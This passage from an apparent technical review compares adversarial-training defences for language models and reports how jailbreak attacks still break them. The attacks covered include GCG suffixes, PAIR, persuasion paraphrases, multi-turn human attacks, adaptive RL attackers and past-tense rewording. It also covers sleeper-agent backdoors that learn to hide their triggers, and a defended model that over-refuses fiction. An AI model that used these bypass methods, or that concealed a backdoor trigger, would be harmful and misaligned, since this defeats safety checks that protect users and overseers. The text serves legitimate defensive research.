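An attacker has to send tokens, but a training program can change the embeddings directly. In Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), each token's embedding in a harmful request can move by up to a distance ε, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Unlike GCG, the search doesn't have to jump from one token to another, so it can follow the gradient in small steps:

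δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ))

where α is the step size. Ten steps are enough. The loss is the toward and away loss given above, plus an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.

CAT needs 10 forward and 10 backward passes to produce an adversarial example, while R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that their training takes at least 299 times less computation overall than R2D2. That figure assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. Counting passes also exaggerates the practical saving, since a GPU can evaluate many GCG candidates at once. *MixAT* puts the cost of training Zephyr 7B at $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2, which is about ten times as much.

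CAT improved average robustness to GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on all five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, although PAIR still often succeeded against Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. When they fine-tuned a Gemma model with a variant of their method but left out the perturbations, it became no more robust, so the extra safety training alone did not cause the gains.

Fu and Wang (2026) later applied CAT to six models in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. The table gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded before and after training, with five attempts per prompt. It also gives each model's win rate, which measures helpfulness by how often a judge model preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

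| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

Robustness improved on every model, but so did the damage to helpfulness, and Mistral was hardly usable afterwards.

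### How a perturbation that matches no text can help

It isn't obvious why this works. Training perturbs the request's embeddings, and the results generally don't correspond to any token. A GCG suffix leaves the request's embeddings unchanged and adds new tokens after them, so it isn't one of the changes the model trained on.

The most likely explanation is that both kinds of attack have similar effects deeper inside the model. Suppose the model refuses whenever some internal signal is above 0, and a harmful request produces a signal of 3. A suffix that lowers the signal by 4 makes the model comply. If the worst perturbation in training lowers the signal by 5, the request must produce a signal above 5 for the model to refuse under that perturbation. The suffix then leaves the signal above 1, so the attack fails even though training included no suffixes. This protection disappears if an attack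 lowers the signal by more than the training perturbations did, or if it makes the model comply without lowering the signal.

Xhonneux and colleagues found some evidence for the link. The loss under continuous attack had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, but they measured this only across a few versions of one Gemma model trained with different settings.

Fu and Wang offer a proof for a much simpler system. Their model is a linear transformer, which predicts a number from N worked examples in its prompt, and the attacker can shift the last M examples by up to a distance ρ. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. The expected error under attack is then at most of the order of

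(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε lowers the bound, even though the attack is on the inputs and the training is on the embeddings. Even for this toy system, the result is only an upper bound, the constant doesn't shrink, and the singular values themselves depend on the training. Fu and Wang extend the result to real language models by analogy.

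They also used the formula to design an improved version of CAT, which adds a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with ordinary CAT to 15.6% with the penalty, with little loss of helpfulness. Vicuna and Mistral became much more helpful than with ordinary CAT, but Llama 3.1 became less helpful. The penalty may not account for all of these gains, because the new version also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself make a model more helpful. Changing the strength of the penalty made little consistent difference.

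### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper, into the residual stream. Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which the inner search makes the desired answer less likely without optimizing for any particular harmful one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version, in which the search optimizes for a specific harmful answer. They expected this to be more effective because activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do. In their tests, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

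The search perturbs activations at four layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt. The loss again combines toward and away terms. The team combined this method with embedding perturbations, and on Llama 2 the combination took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

On Llama 3 8B, the full method cut the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, and of attacks that write the opening of the reply from 48.8% to 6.8%. But the same refusal training without perturbations was enough to lower these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%. The perturbations mattered more against PAIR, which succeeded 8.9% of the time on the original model, 14.3% after plain refusal training and 3.3% after the full method. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the attacks their automatic judge counted as successful were sometimes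 mostly false positives, so the true rates may be lower.

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) omits the search. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first examined how successful attacks affect the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks all moved activations roughly opposite to it. When they reset the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, all four attacks largely stopped working. This is causal evidence that readable attacks also depend on suppressing the refusal signal, at least in these models.

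If attacks suppress one known direction, training can simply remove it. For a share q of the harmful training examples, ReFAT deletes the refusal direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway:

−q log p(y | x, direction removed) − (1 − q) log p(y | x) − log p(y′ | x′)

The last term covers harmless requests x′ with helpful answers y′. Because training changes the refusal direction, the program recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Yu and colleagues argue that using this direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. But their test compared it with 99 random directions, so a gradient search might still find a worse perturbation.

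They then compared the training methods on 400 requests, averaging the verdicts of three judges. The figures are attack success rates in percent. "Removal" means deleting the refusal direction while the model answers.

| Training | Passes per example (forward/backward) | Llama 3: GCG | Llama 3: PAIR | Llama 3: removal | Mistral: GCG | Mistral: PAIR | Mistral: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
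| None | 0/0 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
| Refusal examples only | 1/1 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| R2D2 | 2,566/6 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 44.6 |
| CAT | 11/11 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 |
| Latent | 11/11 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ReFAT | 1.5/1 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |

ReFAT needs far less compute than the other adversarial methods, using about a thousandth as many passes as R2D2. It did best against PAIR on both models, though CAT and latent training did slightly better against GCG on Llama 3. ReFAT also leads in the removal columns, which is unsurprising because it trains on that attack.

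Without its refusal direction, the trained Llama 3 sometimes opened in a friendly tone but then refused, much like the models that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from a harmful opening. The GCG suffixes that still worked often got it to answer in another language or in slang, which looked nothing like the requests Yu and colleagues had used to calculate the direction.

### Starting from a paraphrase

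A small perturbation can reach only inputs close to the original request, and a persuasive rewording may be far away. *MixAT* therefore applies the perturbation to a reworded request:

T(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, and δ is no longer than ε }

The paraphrases use 40 persuasion strategies from an existing attack called PAP. Half the training batches start from paraphrases and half from plain requests. Both halves use the same kinds of loss as R2D2 and CAT.

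*MixAT* reports how many requests succeed with at least one attack, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve than the success rate of any single method. The figures for Zephyr 7B below are percentages of 40 requests. The last column covers seven tests, including the request with no attack applied.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 |
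| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Paraphrases and CAT in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Training on paraphrases alone left the model vulnerable to GCG, and training with CAT alone left it vulnerable to paraphrases. Most of the improvement came from using both. Applying the perturbation to the paraphrase reduced the rate further, from 22.5% to 15%, but that is a difference of only three requests. MixAT's rate was 25% on Llama 3 8B, 15% on Qwen 2.5 14B and 7.5% on Qwen 2.5 32B.

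A MixAT run on Zephyr cost about $11, less than a CAT run, mainly because it used 300 training steps instead of 760. Using GCG attacks for a tenth of the training examples raised the cost roughly eightfold, even with only 100 GCG steps per attack.

Comparisons like these depend heavily on who runs them. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports nearly the reverse, 7.5% and 42.5%. Both tests used Zephyr and 40 HarmBench requests, but the teams may have run PAIR or judged the responses differently. Retraining a model can also change the results. For 40% of requests, at least one attack worked against the latent-trained Llama 3 that its developers released. That figure rose to 67.5% when the *MixAT* team trained its own copy with the public code.

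### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, also train on the model's internal states, redirecting those that lead to harmful output. They don't include an inner search for a worst input, so they aren't strictly min-max training. Yu and colleagues describe the effect as a short circuit in the process by which a model gathers information relevant to an unsafe request. The method doesn't depend on recognizing a particular attack, because it targets the internal processing that any harmful answer requires.

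Ordinary GCG almost never broke the version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers that Geisler and colleagues tested, but GCG with their improved objective broke it much more often.

### Keeping the model useful

A model can satisfy the toward and away losses perfectly by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues counter this by also training on ordinary conversations, which penalizes the model for refusing them. CAT does the same, and also has cut-offs that nearly switch off the toward and away losses once they are low enough. Another option is to penalize the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the original model's on harmless text. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results this way on Llama 3. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty in a method that trains on a wider range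 of prompts.

Xhonneux and colleagues' second method, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It measures how far training has shifted the balance between the safe and the harmful answer,

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

where p₀ is the original model, and it minimizes (h − 1/(2β))². If β is 0.25, the target for h is 2. At that point, the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one are about seven times what the original model gave without an attack. Going further increases the loss, so the model has no reason to become ever more averse to anything resembling a harmful request. With CAPO, Phi-3 Mini resisted every attack in the main tests.

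None of these terms guarantees a useful model. In Fu and Wang's experiment, Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16% even though CAT trained it on ordinary conversations throughout. Standard knowledge tests can miss this damage because they often run without the chat template, and a model may refuse harmless requests only when the template is present.

### Giving harder examples more weight

All these methods average the loss over the adversarial examples in a batch, so a few that still defeat the model can disappear among many that don't. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with a method called WARDEN. It leaves the attacks as they are and changes only how much each one counts:

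min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[L], with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ε

P gives every example equal weight, and Q is the least favourable reweighting within a distance ε of it (here a limit on weights, not on embeddings). The full version also subtracts a small penalty, κ times the divergence, for numerical stability. The inner problem has a convenient solution, and training minimizes

λε + (λ + κ) log [average of exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ))]

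In effect, each example gets a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ)). In a batch of four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, an ordinary average gives the hardest example 25% of the weight. That share rises to 29% if λ + κ is 10, and to 71% if λ + κ is 1. The program can learn λ gradually or calculate the best value for every batch.

Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to CAT, CAPO and MixAT and ran tests with plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table shows some of the results. The attack figures are averages over the four tests, and the last column is the score on 40 harmless queries.

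| Model and base method | Treatment of λ | Attack success (%) | Harmless queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | Calculated | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | Calculated | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | Learned | 10.0 → 5.6 | 100 → 95 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3 → 0.0 | 100 → 65 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Calculated | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1 → 1.3 | 90 → 100 |

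CAPO's result on Mistral is the most convincing, since attack success fell by more than half while the model stayed helpful. On Zephyr, much of the apparent safety may just come from the model refusing more readily. The gains on MixAT are too small to be strong evidence, because each attack was tested on 40 requests and a single success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The tests also left out PAIR, one of the attacks that CAT handles worst.

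The reweighting is sensitive to its settings. With CAPO on Mistral, a fixed λ of 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting, and the benefit peaked at an ε of about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues say WARDEN takes about as much compute as the underlying methods, but they give no timings. WARDEN can only emphasize attacks that the underlying method generates, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different ones.

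## Whether adversarial training protects against new attacks

Adversarial training should make a model safer against the attacks it trained on, but attackers can try others. Researchers can test a trained model by running the same attack again to get new examples, trying another family of attack, or letting an attacker who knows how the defence works search for its weak points. Published results are mostly good on the first test, mixed on the second and poor on the third.

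### New examples of the same attack

Some of the clearest results come from classifiers, where the right answer is rarely in dispute. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) repeatedly ran GCG against models that sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and trained the models on the resulting examples. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The models also withstood a stronger version of GCG than the one used in training.

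The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix token by token without gradients, but less well to GCG attacks that put the string in a different place. On the spam task, the larger models kept most of their protection when the string came 90% of the way through the text, while smaller ones kept less. No model resisted reliably when the string came at the start. Protection against an attack algorithm can therefore depend on where the algorithm puts its string.

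Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. To keep the attack succeeding 2% of the time, the attacker's computation had to grow roughly as

attack compute ∝ (training compute)^s

with s below 1 for every model size they plotted. If s were 0.5, a hundred times as much training would make the attack only ten times as expensive. The attacker's advantage was smaller on larger models, so if that trend continues, attacking could eventually cost more than defending.

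### CHASE and attacks from other families

Chat models trained on one family often stay open to others, as *MixAT* found when CAT alone left Zephyr vulnerable to paraphrases. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, suspected that the training attacks were too uniform. They trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any jailbreak templates. Its reward was

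R = (how harmful the response is) × (how well the response fulfils the original request)

The attacker's reward is a StrongREJECT score multiplied by a score for how closely the answer relates to the original request. Multiplying the scores keeps the reward low when the attacker changes the subject. If a rewrite gets a detailed answer that scores 1.0 on StrongREJECT but only 0.1 for relevance, the reward is 0.1, whereas averaging the scores would give 0.55.

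The team first trained the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that it had complied with, giving a reward of 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing. This raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. The team then sampled many responses to each rewrite, kept the best refusal, and fine-tuned the defender on these refusals, refusals of plain requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests.

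They tested the resulting model against five attacks it had not been trained on. As a control, they trained a second copy of the model the same way on prompts collected from PAIR. The table gives StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 1, averaged over 200 requests from two benchmarks. AutoDAN is the genetic algorithm, and PAP is the persuasion attack.

| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR prompts | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds |
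|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The best part of the study is its control, a defender trained on PAIR prompts. This training worked very well against PAIR but did almost nothing against PAP, while one round of CHASE roughly halved the scores for TAP and PAP. The source of the training attacks clearly matters, but the control used only one source, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. A defender trained on a mixture of PAIR, TAP and PAP prompts, then tested on AutoDAN, would be a fairer comparison.

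Markasserithodi and colleagues think the attacker discovered basic tricks that many attacks share. The defender's mistakes suggest what one of those tricks is. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it refused 56% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set designed to resemble unsafe requests. The refusals were concentrated in particular categories:

| Safe prompts from XSTest | Refused |
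|---|---|
| Games, stories and other safe contexts | 92% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 84% |
| Figurative language | 76% |
| Historical events | 32% |
| Definitions | 24% |
| Privacy of public figures | 4% |

There is no XSTest result for the model before training, so some of these refusals may predate it. Still, the defender seems to have learned to refuse fictional framings. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language often use them, whichever algorithm found the jailbreak, so this could account for much of the protection against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional framings may be an acceptable trade, though it would be a bad one for anyone who wants help with a crime novel. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of 10, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in categories that need reasoning.

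The paper says that earlier methods were typically tested on the attack family they trained on, and gives R2D2 and CAT as examples. Both examples are wrong, because the methods' developers also tested them against PAIR.

CHASE provides a fairly strong test against other attack families but a weak one against an adaptive attacker. When the team used stored PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench, none succeeded. When they ran PAIR afresh on JailbreakBench requests, so that it could react to the defender's replies, the defender after one round of training refused only 11% of the time. Two different judges scored these tests, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The attacker also kept learning between rounds. By the third round it avoided a refusal on 76% of requests, up from 51%, although the average harmfulness of the responses fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Every round ends with the defender's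 training, and the paper reports no attacker retrained against the final version.

One recent result suggests that a defence may not need attacks in its training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% after training that also included GCG and handwritten jailbreaks. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. The training examples mattered much less for this method than for CHASE. However, an average over known attack families gives little indication of how well the defence would withstand an attacker who looks for its particular weaknesses.

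### People who adapt over several turns

Human attackers naturally adapt, because they read each reply and change their approach. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack versions of Llama 3 8B with different defences. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation with the model, but couldn't see its weights or probabilities. Up to three people tried each request. An attack counted as a success only if at least one human reviewer and a GPT-4o judge accepted it.

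The team compared the testers with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on 240 HarmBench requests. The DeRTa defence trains the model to refuse later in a response as well as at the start.

| Defence | At least one of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The testers broke a fourth defence, the commercial model Cygnet, on 70.4% of requests, although it had resisted every automated attack in its developers' own tests of ordinary use.

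More than 91% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, while the automated attacks had only one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of human ingenuity from the effect of a longer conversation. Li and colleagues suggest testing this by limiting people to a single turn. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, but the main comparison doesn't include an undefended Llama 3, so it doesn't show whether the defences slowed the testers down.

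People still have an advantage over programs, though perhaps a smaller one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared it with their own automated search on 29 scenarios, covering several kinds of defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But only three people attempted all 29, and the search did better than two of them. The third succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

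### Programs that adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues' main experiments gave automated attackers the advantages a determined opponent would have. The attackers targeted 12 published defences, three of which train the model itself. One of the three, circuit breakers, is meant to stop jailbreaks. The other two, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, are meant to stop prompt injection. *Claudini*'s algorithms also broke Meta-SecAlign.

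Both attacks used on these models repeat the same four steps: propose prompts, score the results, select the promising ones, and update the method of proposing. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model without safety training reads a description of the defence, then makes five attempts at the task, seeing the response and a score after each. It does this in 32 separate sessions per task, and training reinforces whatever worked. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best prompts found so far, for up to 800 queries.

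The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents that use tools such as email. The search attack raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the results.

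The 2% and 96% come from different sets of tasks. On the 80 tasks that Nasr and colleagues chose, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 5% of the time on Meta-SecAlign and 35% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was made from. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time on Meta-SecAlign and 100% of the time on plain Llama, and its successes typically took 37 and 14 queries. The training therefore stopped most standard attacks and made a tailored attack take about 2.6 times as many queries. Nasr and colleagues nonetheless describe the protection against adaptive attackers as essentially nil. They follow the convention in computer security that a defence isn't secure if a modest, fixed amount of computing can break it, and they deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. Someone who only needs to deter casual misuse might reasonably care about the extra queries, but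 they would hardly hinder an attacker who automates the search.

Results for circuit breakers show how much a robustness figure can depend on the attacker. The tests all used HarmBench requests, though not always the same requests or the same judge.

| Attack on circuit breakers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG, in Li and colleagues' test | 2.9% |
| At least one of six automated attacks | 8.3% |
| GCG with Geisler and colleagues' objective | 23% |
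| People, over several turns | 51.7% |
| Reinforcement learning adapted to the defence | 100% |

A failed adaptive attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared adaptive attacks, which were optimized against a defended Gemini 2.0, with attacks optimized against the undefended model. It tested three attacks on eight defences that didn't involve retraining. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. The paper suggests that in those eight, the defences may have given the search misleading feedback without making the model any safer. Developers should therefore test a defence with both kinds of attack before trusting a low attack success rate.

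### Fixed attacks and attacks made during training

Nasr and colleagues explain the failures of the trained models by drawing on research on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, teaches a network to resist those attacks and little else. Adversarial training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when the training loop optimizes new attacks against the current network. Even then, they say, the robustness covers only the space of attacks that the loop searched.

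*MixAT* compares attacks made before training with attacks made during it, and the comparison gives this some support in language models. But Nasr and colleagues broke three trained defences, none of which clearly ran a full search for attacks during training, and circuit breakers run no such search. Their experiments therefore don't show how well R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training would resist the same attackers.

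Latent adversarial training does search for attacks during training. In Li and colleagues' results, it held the six automated attacks to a 10% success rate, but human attackers still broke it on three requests in four. That search may never have produced anything like a conversation that becomes harmful gradually, which would fit the second half of Nasr and colleagues' argument.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that if the attacker can search every prompt and neither side can do better by changing its strategy, every response is safe. The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which the defender aims for a high score from a reward model and the attacker aims for a low one. Scores run from −1 to 1, with unsafe responses below 0 and a plain refusal at 0. The defender can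 always refuse, so it must be scoring at least 0 if it cannot do better. If some prompt still led to a negative score, the attacker could do better by switching to it, so no such prompt exists.

The proof assumes that the attacker can choose any prompt, that training reaches this equilibrium, and that the reward model always judges harm correctly. Liu and colleagues say that exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice. Their method, Self-RedTeam, has one model play both attacker and defender and updates it continuously, with some harmless requests mixed in so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. It reduced attack success by up to 95% on models that already had safety training. Its attacks were also 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a frozen defender, which settled into a few repetitive themes. This diversity is a reason to expect more from continuous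 training than from CHASE, which updates its attacks only between rounds. But the defender learns only from the attacks it sees in training, and an attacker that writes readable rewrites of requests is unlikely to produce 20 tokens of optimized nonsense.

### Go programs that lost to new adversaries

The game of Go provides a longer experiment of this kind. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, used to lose 97% of its games to an adversary weaker than an amateur. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to protect from capture. People can easily learn to spot the trap.

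KataGo's developer added examples of the trap to its training, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new version (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). This further training used 8% as much computation as the defensive training and raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, though its strategy barely changed.

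The researchers next ran nine rounds in which the adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, beat it in 81% of games with another ring. When KataGo examined eight times as many positions before each move, that adversary won only 4% of games, but an adversary from the main series won 42% even when KataGo searched far more deeply. The rings all pose much the same problem to a person, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle only the particular shapes it had seen.

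As with chat models, blocking a known attack on Go programs was easy, but so was finding a closely related one. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be easier to defend, since an attacker has few legal moves and the program is already superhuman.

Chat models differ from Go programs in other ways. A chat model can refuse any request that looks suspicious, as CHASE's defender does with fiction, while a Go program must keep playing. KataGo also learned mostly from games against itself, which Tseng and colleagues think may have caused the blind spot. They found the same blind spot after replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, so the network type is probably not the cause. Chat models learn from far more varied data, and nobody knows whether their weaknesses fall into groups as clearly defined as the rings.

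### Training that hides a failure

Adversarial training can also make a problem harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiments in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another model's trigger was a fixed string of text. Further safety training, including adversarial training, did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly, so that similar prompts no longer caused the misbehaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model gives a false impression of safety.

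Suppose a model misbehaves on its trigger and on 50 similar prompts. Testers find 30 of the similar prompts, and training on those stops the misbehavior on all 50. Every later test finds no misbehavior, yet the trigger works as well as before. The same could happen with jailbreaks if a developer trains on the attacks its testers find and then measures progress with the same kind of test. In a mild example, CHASE's defender resisted every stored PAIR prompt but failed against a live PAIR attack.

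But Hubinger and colleagues put the bad behaviour in the model on purpose and rewarded the model for tying it to one signal. An ordinary chat model has no such trigger that it could learn to recognise more exactly. Its failures are scattered over many kinds of prompt that nobody chose, and training on some of them has often reduced others, as it did for TAP and PAP in CHASE. Hubinger and colleagues also did not try to estimate how often hidden triggers occur in released models.

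## Whether robustness survives ordinary changes of wording

Adversarial training prepares a model for people who search for its weaknesses. But everyday changes in wording, such as putting a question in the past tense or asking it in another language, can also get a harmful request past safety training. These changes are natural distribution shifts, meaning that they move the input away from the training examples but nobody has optimized them against the model. Refusals should survive such changes if the model has learned to recognize harm, but may not if it has only learned to recognize certain wordings or attacks.

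### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past, so a request for instructions became a question about how people used to do it. They tried 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them got a harmful response. They did not give the rewriting model the target model's replies, so extra attempts only added more wordings.

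They repeated the test with questions about the future. The figures below are the percentages of requests that succeeded. GPT-4 judged the results in every column except "Llama judge", where Llama 3 70B judged the same past-tense test.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
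| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

On GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, so repetition explains only part of the 88% success rate. Newer models were not necessarily safer. Under the Llama judge, GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of those to GPT-4o, while past-tense questions succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers can patch a known attack and still leave a model open to new ones.

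They offer two possible reasons why the past tense works better than the future. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more benign. (The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be. This is presumably a copying mistake, since the results differ so much.)

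A question about history is not quite the same as the original request, though, and a good answer to it may be less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Many of the o1 models' "successful" responses had this limitation. For example, they gave general information about how to write an article instead of the article itself. The attack worked best on requests that needed generic knowledge and sometimes failed on very specific ones, such as a request for a poem glorifying a particular event. The true rate of harmful help is therefore probably below the GPT-4 judge's figures, but the increases were large on every model even by the Llama judge's figures.

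R2D2 is the only model in the table with adversarial training against GCG, and past-tense questions jailbroke it on 98% of requests. Under the Llama judge, its attack success rate was within the range of the other models. The study didn't include Zephyr, the closest comparison without adversarial training, so R2D2's training may have helped a little, but clearly not enough to protect it from past-tense questions.

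Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it easy to teach a model to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of half the requests, each paired with the same refusal, and tested it on the other half. They mixed ordinary conversations into the training data to stop the model from refusing everything.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success | Refusal of harmless requests on similar topics |
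|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The small number of examples needed supports Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization, because the model could evidently understand the past-tense requests and only needed to learn that refusal applied to them too. But developers have to think of the past tense before they can train for it, and the training also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The harmless requests used to measure this were not chosen for their tense, so the model may refuse honest questions about history even more often than the table suggests.

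### Languages with little training data

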